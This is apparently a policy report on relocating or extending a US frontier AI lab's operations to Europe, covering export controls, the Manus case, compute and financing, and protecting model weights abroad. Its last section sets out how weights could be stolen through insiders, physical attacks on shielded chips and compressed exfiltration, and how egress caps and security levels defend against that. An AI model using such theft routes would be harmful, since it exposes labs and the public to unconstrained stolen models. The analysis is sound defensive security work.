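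Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

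The crackdown has limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which should spare part of ByteDance's business. But host countries are now at risk as well. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls among the possible consequences for a country that tolerates evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS, unusually, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

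Four days before the announcement, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people who said that Chinese developers were trying to rent chip capacity abroad before Washington acted. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were revising their spending plans in favour of Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

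The United States changed the conditions for chips that were already installed abroad, which is the part of this history most relevant to a European host. An operator in Frankfurt could buy its hardware lawfully and find a few years later that serving a particular customer put its next delivery at risk. Tencent and its rivals can fall back on domestic suppliers, even if the chips are worse, but Europe has no comparable supplier.

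### Why Manus moved to Singapore

Manus began as a product of Butterfly Effect, a company founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched in March 2025. Around April or May, the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the business at about $500 million.

The law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) traces Manus's move abroad to the US reaction to an American investment in the company. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies. US critics objected that American capital was funding a Chinese competitor in a strategic field, and US authorities reportedly examined the investment. Soon afterwards, Manus began cutting its Chinese staff and moved its headquarters, senior researchers and probably its intellectual property to Singapore.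 It also reportedly deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

The timing suggests that Manus was mainly trying to keep its access to American investors, so its case is more about US restrictions on investment than on chips. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes offshore restructuring as common among Chinese start-ups, which want lighter rules on data, investment and technology exports as well as foreign capital. Lawyers call the practice "Singapore washing".

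Manus's move abroad seemed to work at first. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion, four times its valuation that spring. Meta promised to wind down Manus's remaining Chinese operations and said that no Chinese owners would be left.

### How Beijing reversed the sale

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. On 27 April a different body, the state planning agency's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it, according to CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement was one line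 long and did not name Meta.

The office was using measures that took effect in 2021. They cover foreign takeovers of Chinese businesses in fields such as key technologies and internet services, and their definition of control includes influence over a company's staff or technology. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, it can order the parties to undo it.

Manus was a Singapore company by then, but Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business and give little weight to where its holding company is based. Engineers had developed much of the technology in China, the founding team was Chinese, and the system reportedly depended on data connected to the country. Zhou thinks the authorities also saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade them, so it may have made matters worse.

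Technology-export law probably also played a part. China keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to send abroad, and Withers thinks Manus's reasoning software likely fell under an entry for personalised recommendation technology. This is an informed guess, because the one-line statement gave no reasons. The entry is also a poor fit for an agent that writes reports and browses the web. Nobody had to test the argument, because the investment measures were enough to undo the deal.

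The parties had not submitted the $2 billion sale for review beforehand, which was a poor risk to take with a deal that large. According to Withers, most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing, because the measures set no specific penalty for not filing and the worst outcome was an order to reverse the deal.

*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta insisted its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law". That may have been true under Singaporean law. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) links to its earlier report that Singapore had found no breach of local law but respected other countries' security concerns. Singapore's position did little to help Manus, which had moved there for protection.

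Beijing also had power over individuals. In March the Financial Times reported that Beijing had stopped Manus's Singapore-based founders from leaving China. A foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing of such a ban. If the report is right, the authorities restricted the founders a month before ruling on the sale, and a Singapore court's view of the order would have made little difference to the founders.

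Meta soon gave in, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to phase out the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China that month. On 1 September, Manus became independent again under its three founders. Caixin's sources say that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), paid Meta $2 billion for it.

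The separation also affected some customers. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that certain users were told in August that Manus would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition. They had less than two weeks to make copies.

Manus's business recovered well. In October, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put its value at twice what Meta had paid. So a home state can reclaim a company without ruining it, at least when the company is small and domestic investors are ready to buy it back.

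### Beijing's new controls on departures

China has since made it harder to repeat what Manus did. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 give regulators oversight of an overseas investment throughout its life. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) found that many investors no longer trusted the strategy of moving to Singapore and then selling to a large American company. Yet some founders were unfazed. Ellen Cheng, a Chinese entrepreneur in Singapore who works with AI start-ups, said they already knew that Chinese law on talent and data would still apply to them abroad.

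Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) adds that officials need not tell the person if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The government says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. But even before the new rules, it had reportedly begun to keep senior AI engineers from travelling because it worried that Western companies would poach them (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026).

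In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a model containing restricted technology is placed on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Models already published openly would be exempt. A company in Vienna could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need a licence to install it on a server there.

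This is close to where most American lawyers think US law draws the line, and the opposite of what the June order did. It may not last, since Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. For now the process looks manageable, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

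### Where the comparison with an American lab fails

In the chip cases, the United States restricted the hardware, while China, the developers' home country, had good reason to let them rent it elsewhere. China's October proposals even offer simpler licensing to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. If a US lab moved work to Europe, the US government would control the chips and, as the lab's home government, also have authority over the company, its American staff and the technology they developed in the United States.

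Chinese developers lacked chips, and they could use some by renting servers in Malaysia. Anthropic had plenty of chips in June, including some in Stockholm, but the US government had forbidden it to serve foreigners, and more servers would not have solved that problem.

Manus is the closer parallel because its home state objected to what it was doing. But it was much easier to move than Anthropic would be, because its main asset was software that coordinates several AI models, and a fairly small team could carry on the work from another city. Anthropic would leave behind most of its data centres and thousands of employees, and the US government could cite both as evidence that the business was still American.

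Several differences favour Europe, however. Manus was moving to China's main rival, whereas Anthropic would be moving to US allies, although the June order made no exception for allies. Singapore is a small state that chose not to quarrel with Beijing, and the EU could put up more resistance if its members agreed to. An American company can also sue its government with a real prospect of winning, as Anthropic has done against the Pentagon, and the United States has no power as broad as China's to stop engineers from leaving the country.

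Zhou compares China's investment review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American businesses and, since a 2018 law, some minority stakes in companies with critical technology. The US president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. Moving Anthropic's legal seat while keeping the same American shareholders might not trigger a review, but a European state fund's purchase of a large stake with a board seat probably would. The "participation" in Pröll's letter could therefore involve US as well as EU authorities.

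## The computing power, electricity and money a lab needs

Manus could carry on from Singapore because its main asset was software. Anthropic's largest operating expense, however, is computing, which cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A European host would have to provide sites with enough chips and electricity, and someone would have to finance them. The size of those sites depends on whether the lab trains models there or only runs them.

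### Why training needs one huge site and inference does not

A lab trains a frontier model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates small corrections to the model's weights. The chips must combine their corrections before the next step can start, so one slow connection can delay the whole training run. Labs therefore put the chips on one campus, or on a few campuses with very fast links between them. Such a campus can use as much electricity as a large city. It can be far from customers, and the lab can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy.

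Inference is easier to spread out because one copy of a finished model usually fits on a single server or rack and can answer users without waiting for the other copies. The chips need plenty of fast memory, but a lab can install them a few megawatts at a time in ordinary data centres. Distance adds little to the wait. The round trip from Vienna to Virginia adds about a tenth of a second, while the model may take half a minute to write its answer. The service must run day and night, with enough spare capacity for the busiest hours.

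Training and inference are less sharply divided than they used to be. Much of a model's later training now consists of letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. The attempts are a form of inference, so a lab can run them away from the main campus.

Anthropic can also use several kinds of chips. Forlini describes software that distributes the company's work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. A European site with any of these four could therefore be useful to Anthropic, though American companies design them all.

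A European operator that only ran a copy of Claude might start with a few tens of megawatts. Training the next Claude in Europe would take a campus larger than any AI site that appears to be running there today.

### What one lab uses and what Europe has

In March 2026, Leicht compared Anthropic's computing power with that of EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing network. Anthropic had about a million Trainium2 chips coming online through Amazon's Rainier project, which includes a 2.2-gigawatt campus. All of EuroHPC had roughly 57,000 accelerators, the chips used for AI work, so by that count Anthropic's total was more than 17 times as large.

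Chips differ in computing power, however. By the manufacturers' figures, a Trainium2 performs about 1.3 quadrillion simple operations a second at the low precision common in AI, and Nvidia's H100 about 2 quadrillion. A million Trainium2 chips therefore have about as much computing power as 650,000 H100s. Adjusting for this does not help Europe much, because many EuroHPC chips are older and slower than an H100. EuroHPC machines also serve thousands of scientific projects, so no lab could have all the machines to itself.

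Leicht's comparison leaves out private data centres. American cloud companies have large sites in Europe, and Amazon was running Fable 5 in Stockholm on launch day. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that Europe used 15% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, or about 7 gigawatts on average. Most of that powered ordinary computing, such as email, banking and video. Europe therefore has far more computing power than 57,000 chips provide, but little of it would suit a frontier lab, and American companies control much of what would.

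The gap has grown since March. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), Germany's JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November, and a second European system of its class, Alice Recoque, is expected in 2027. In April, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

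By May, Anthropic had also agreed to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI, for $1.25 billion a month through 2029. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of SpaceX. Augment understands the deal to give Anthropic exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a cancellable contract for two clusters. On either account, Anthropic added to its main supply by renting nearly four times as many chips as the EU's public system has. By October, its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion.

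Anthropic disclosed its total commitments in the papers it filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November version listed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A week later the figure was $900.9 billion. Some of the contracts run until 2045, so the more useful figure for annual spending is the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about three times Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing in the spring.

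### Projects for American labs outside the United States

The best-known European project for an American lab is in Narvik, in northern Norway, which is outside the EU but inside its single market. When OpenAI announced it in July 2025, the plan was for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. The developer is Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the computing power. By September 2026, Nscale's contractor had agreements for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and planned to finish in 2027, as Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. The project is under construction, but it is late, and the buildings under contract have less than half the capacity first announced.

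Nscale wants to build much more in Norway and has applied for up to a gigawatt in Hemnes, farther south, but the queue for grid connections is already full. Valle (2026) reports in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the company can get the power only if other applicants drop out. Such queues can exaggerate real demand, because developers apply for more sites than they expect to build, but they still make it hard to promise a lab a date when power will be available.

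Britain's record is worse. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease computing at a £2 billion data centre that Nscale planned in Loughton, north-east of London, but pulled out in October 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that the date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed to the site. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, also attributes the withdrawal to the wait for power.

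In April, OpenAI left Stargate UK, its project in north-east England. *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*, an article by Дорошенко on a Ukrainian technology site, claims that the project never had confirmed funding or a grid connection, and that the advertised investment was only a theoretical value for the equipment. This is a weak source for a serious claim, but other large announcements have followed a similar pattern.

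Some of the trouble may be specific to Nscale rather than to Europe. In November Microsoft also declined an option to more than double another Nscale contract, according to Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) found that only about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in Nscale's contracts were active at the end of August. Nscale's site in Glomfjord, Norway, was six months late because of leaking cooling systems, local regulations and construction delays.

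ByteDance is the customer at Glomfjord, so BIS's November rule on remote access may affect the site too. If ByteDance needed a licence and could not get one, an American lab might be able to take over the space.

Nscale is a European supplier, but its largest deal with Anthropic is in West Virginia. In August Anthropic agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion for GPU capacity at the Monarch campus there, and it can end part of the agreement if Nscale misses a delivery deadline. Røise (2026) reported in *Nscale er i dialog om ny milliardavtale med KI-gigant* that the two companies were discussing a new $45 billion deal in October.

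France has the most ambitious plan in Europe, a one-gigawatt supercomputer from the computing company Fluidstack. Leicht noted in March that the plan had got no further than a memorandum of understanding. But if Anthropic wanted a French site, it could work with a company that already supplies it in the United States. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists Fluidstack's American subsidiary as a provider of data-centre development and operations for the lab.

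The Gulf states have done more to attract American labs. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that the local company G42 would build a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 has capital and can get planning permission more easily than a European developer. It still needed American permission for the chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a small fraction of what a one-gigawatt site holds.

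### An estimate for one gigawatt in Europe

These projects and contracts allow a rough estimate of what a one-gigawatt site would involve. The number of chips is the site's power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Colossus 1 has 300 megawatts for about 220,000 GPUs, or 1.36 kilowatts each. OpenAI's original plan for Narvik implied 2.3 kilowatts each, because newer chips are faster and draw more power.

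22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, reports that recent deals for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, puts Anthropic's contract with Nscale in West Virginia at 460 megawatts for six years. At $44.6 billion, that is about $16.2 million per megawatt a year. This supports 22V's figure but is not an independent check, since 22V names Nscale's deals as one of its sources.

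22V also estimates that a "powered shell", a building with an electricity supply but no chips, costs about $2 million per megawatt a year.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at the Colossus 1 ratio | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.36 kW | About 730,000 |
| Chips, at the planned Narvik ratio | 1,000 MW ÷ 2.3 kW | About 430,000 |
| Electricity at full load | 1 GW × 8,760 hours | 8.8 terawatt-hours a year |
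| Rent, with chips | 1,000 MW × $16m | $16bn a year |
| Rent for the powered shell alone | 1,000 MW × $2m | $2bn a year |
| Six years' rent, with chips | $16bn × 6 | $96bn |
| Time to first buildings, with a grid connection | Narvik, announcement to planned completion | About two years |
| Time to first buildings, without one | Loughton's wait for power | Into the 2030s |

The table mixes generations of hardware. Vera Rubin chips use more power than those in Memphis, so $16 billion a year would rent fewer than 730,000 of them, though each would be much faster. The rents also come from American deals, and building in Europe may cost more.

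The xAI contract is a poor guide to price because it may cover more than one cluster. If the $15 billion a year paid only for Colossus 1's 300 megawatts, the price would be $50 million per megawatt, three times the West Virginia price. Some premium for capacity at short notice is plausible, since Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts.

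About an eighth of the rent pays for the powered shell. Most of the rest pays for chips and other equipment, and the largest part of that would go to American companies. A European government could subsidise the whole shell and still have little effect on the total rent.

Electricity prices matter less than the public debate suggests. The site would use roughly an eighth as much electricity as Austria. Every extra €10 per megawatt-hour adds about €88 million a year, so a site that paid €50 more than an American competitor would spend an extra €440 million a year, which is only about 3% of the rent. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists high energy costs first among Europe's barriers, ahead of slow planning and fragmented capital markets. For a site full of expensive chips, delay probably matters more than energy costs, because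 with each year of waiting the lab loses a year of sales and is left with older hardware than it could have bought.

American developers often shorten the wait by generating their own power. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will run on gas plants built for them, and the company will pay for the fuel whatever its price. Gas is much more expensive in Europe, but a lab might likewise accept the higher price to open two or three years earlier. The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a regulation that the Commission proposed in June, is meant to speed up permits, but faster permits alone won't add grid capacity.

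Leicht concluded in March that any European site would come years too late. That is probably true for moving a whole lab, since Anthropic could not stop training for two years while it waited. It is less convincing for a lab that only wants more capacity. Anthropic normally buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but some of its leases begin as late as 2028, and it has plans for Google chips up to 2031. A Norwegian or French site that opened in 2029 would fit that schedule.

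### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU's own answer to the shortage is the AI gigafactory, a very large computing centre that public and private money would jointly fund. The Commission opened a competition for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It hopes for €30 billion in total. A little over €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and the other €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*).

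Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion of this money has been committed and that the chips would remain American. The Commission wants the sites to operate by the middle of 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. That leaves less than two years to choose the winners, finance them and build the sites.

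AI Frontiers wrote in June that the EU had scaled its plans down and had repeatedly delayed CADA. A month later the Commission raised the number of sites because so many consortia had shown interest. Having more sites is politically attractive because more countries get one, but each site gets less money. If all €30 billion arrived, each site would have about €4.3 billion, which would rent roughly 50 megawatts for six years at the West Virginia price. The money would go further if it were used to buy the equipment, because rent includes the supplier's profit and financing costs, but it would probably still pay for less than a quarter of a gigawatt.

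A gigafactory could run a frontier model for governments, hospitals or universities and train smaller models, but it could not replace the computing power Anthropic uses in America. Anthropic has to pay about twice as much for computing in a single year as the EU hopes to raise for the entire gigafactory programme. A contract with an American lab would give a site the guaranteed buyer that Leicht thinks public centres lack. But the governments paying for the sites would have to accept an American company as the main user of a project they had promoted as a step towards independence.

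### Capital and the listing in New York

Leicht doubted that a London listing could match one in New York, and Anthropic's IPO supports his doubt. The Delaware company sold about $81 billion of shares on Nasdaq in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

European venture-capital funds are far smaller than American ones. *What Anthropic's IPO Really Means for Europe* (Toma, 2026) cites a European Central Bank estimate that American funds hold around €930 billion in assets and EU-based funds about €150 billion. Anthropic's share sale was worth nearly half the assets of the EU-based funds. In 2024, investment in more mature start-ups came to about $133 billion in the United States and $21.3 billion in Europe.

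A company of Anthropic's size has outgrown venture capital, so Europe's larger investors are a better measure of whether the continent could fund it. Europe has enormous pension funds and insurers, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is one of the world's largest investors. They already invest in American shares. But few European institutions are used to putting tens of billions into one risky company, and fragmented markets make it harder to assemble such sums.

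Much of the money for Anthropic's computing comes from its suppliers. Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, may finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent through notes. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These companies want to sell chips and cloud services, so they might well finance a site in Norway on similar terms if it bought as much.

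The capital-markets argument is therefore a stronger case against moving the parent company than against building capacity abroad. A company with a Nasdaq listing can rent a data centre in France without raising money from French investors. Anthropic builds very little itself. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, when it had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Landlords and lenders pay for the construction because the lab has promised to pay rent.

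The same contracts would still bind the company if it moved. Some require it to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it, and some power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would still owe rent in West Virginia, even if the US government stopped it from using the machines there.

Anthropic's compute commitments also make it a riskier tenant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the payments are fixed while customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic would still have to honour its existing contracts, so it would look for savings at sites it had not yet committed to, which currently include most possible sites in Europe. A host that built for one lab would also have to worry that the equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, while a grid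 connection or power plant lasts for decades. It would be sensible for the host to ask for minimum payments over a long period, or to design a site that another tenant could use.

### Shortages and opposition in the United States

American labs have their own reasons to look abroad for computing power. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs before. In March 2026 it tightened the limits on how much paying customers could use Claude at peak hours. AI Frontiers argues that this gives Europe an opportunity, because a lab that has to rent from a direct competitor should welcome any large site with power.

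American voters are also turning against data centres. On 3 November they sided against the industry in nearly all the local measures they decided, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Opponents were mainly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Anthropic had already promised to cover any increase its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices.

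The local votes will slow some projects, but most of the country did not vote on the question. Anthropic's existing American contracts will keep it supplied for years. Europeans could react the same way once the sites are near their homes. Norwegians already argue about who should get their cheap hydropower, and a gigawatt site would intensify that argument.

*The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief by Antonio Calcara for the Brussels research centre CSDS, draws a more cautious lesson from the American trouble, citing investors' doubts about whether AI infrastructure will earn enough as well as the votes. Calcara wants Europe to concentrate on the parts of the industry where it is already strong, while still investing in the others to reduce its dependence over time. On that view, a government should be slow to commit billions to a lab's data centre at the top of a boom. But the doubts could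 also lower the price. If American investors become reluctant to finance the next campus, a European pension fund that can wait for its returns and has a site with a grid connection would have much more bargaining power than it had in March.

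## Protecting model weights in a foreign data centre

A European site with power and chips is useful to a frontier lab only if the lab trusts the site with its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice the theft.

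A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model without the lab's safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers were separate from the model, so anyone who stole its weights would have had something close to Mythos 5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts theft with prompt manipulation, which may produce unsafe answers for a while but does not give the attacker an unconstrained copy. Anthropic could respond to the June jailbreak by training a new classifier, but it could not fix a stolen copy on someone else's servers.

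A rival developer would also save the cost of training, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly years of research. States have more to gain than criminals, because they are more likely to have the chips to run a stolen model at scale. A stolen model loses value as labs release better ones, but a thief could do a lot of damage in a few months with a leading hacking model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would try to keep a successful theft secret and the victim might not want to announce it.

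### What changes when the weights are abroad

A popular service already runs many copies of a model in its home country. A foreign site adds more copies, along with another set of technicians, guards, suppliers and network links.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry most about colocation, where several companies rent space in the same building. Colocation sites make up over 90% of public data centres and have about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often swap servers during maintenance, and one of them could plant a spying device or install an altered part.

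Shah and Feldman think such tampering is much easier overseas. They are writing mainly about South-East Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same scarce data-centre space, and they give no example of anyone stealing weights this way. Part of their warning still applies to Europe, because the quickest way to host a model there is to put a few megawatts of chips in an ordinary data centre, where a lab is most likely to share the building with other companies. A campus built for one lab would avoid this problem.

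Foreign intelligence services can also recruit the staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired among the ways to attack an AI lab. These methods work in California too, but foreign spies have long favoured Vienna, partly because Austrian law has traditionally punished espionage only when it harmed Austria.

Unlike a spy, the host government can order a company to disclose data or send police to seize the machines. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always align with American interests.

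Distance also slows the lab's response. At nine in the morning in Frankfurt it is midnight in San Francisco, and the lab's security team there cannot inspect a suspicious server in person. The lab would need its own staff in Europe or have to rely on the operator's.

If researchers moved too, the lab would also have to protect the methods and know-how behind its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge, parts of which a spy could learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Running finished models in Europe would therefore expose much less than doing research there.

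### How secure the labs are today

Most discussion of this subject uses a scale of five security levels introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises each level by the attackers it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
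|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make untargeted or moderate attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

Labs do not say publicly which level they have reached. The leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the industry, said this in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, and added that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops.

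The labs' commitments give some indication of their security level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, which correspond roughly to level 3 because they are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. No lab appears to have claimed level 4.

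Some outsiders are much harsher. War on the Rocks (2025) called the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It relied on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Gladstone had unusually good access to the labs, but it published the report a month before Anthropic introduced those stricter protections.

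Money and speed explain part of the gap. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. It recommends only level 2 for models that give meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because it judges that more security would slow innovation too much. A lab risks falling behind its competitors if it alone accepts the expense and delay.

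The most detailed plan for level 5 is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its goal is for labs to be able to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included Anthropic's deputy security chief and the head of security at Fluidstack, the company behind the planned French supercomputer.

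The draft requires the most sensitive weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, for training and for the lab's internal use. A site serving the public could not meet that requirement in any country. The realistic aim for a European site serving customers is therefore something like level 4, which the labs do not seem to have reached in the United States.

### Encryption and shielded chips

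Encryption protects weights well while they are stored on a disk or sent across the Atlantic, because a thief who steals the drive or taps the cable gets nothing useful without the key. Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chips have to work with the decrypted numbers.

Some newer chips can shield data in use by keeping it in a protected area of memory that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip sends the lab's key server a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The key server releases the decryption key only if both match what the lab has approved. In principle, a German operator could then run Claude on its own machines without seeing the weights.

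Model weights can't yet be fully protected in a foreign data centre. Thiergart and colleagues report that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and that chip makers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is a serious gap abroad, where the operator has the chip in its building and could open it. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several operations that the chip allows individually.

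New designs may help, but hardware features take years to develop. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal from the company OPAQUE for tying weights to approved chips. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it does not show that the method works on them.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

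A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A physical cap on the connection still works even if an attacker has taken over the software. It limits only outgoing data, so the lab can still load new models at full speed.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the lab many more chances to notice.

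Attackers can shorten this by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that weights can be compressed much further than people had thought if the attacker accepts slow, difficult decompression. The table below assumes, for illustration, that compression reduces the file to a tenth of its size.

The cap must also be high enough to let the answers through. Models write in tokens, short pieces of text of about four bytes each. At 50 tokens a second, one answer needs about 1,600 bits a second.

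| Cap on outgoing traffic | Time to copy the weights | Time if compressed to a tenth | Answers the link can carry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9.3 days | 625 |

A tight cap suits a service for a ministry or a hospital group much better than one for a whole country. Sending Anthropic a record of every conversation for safety review, as it required for Fable 5, would use up more of the allowance.

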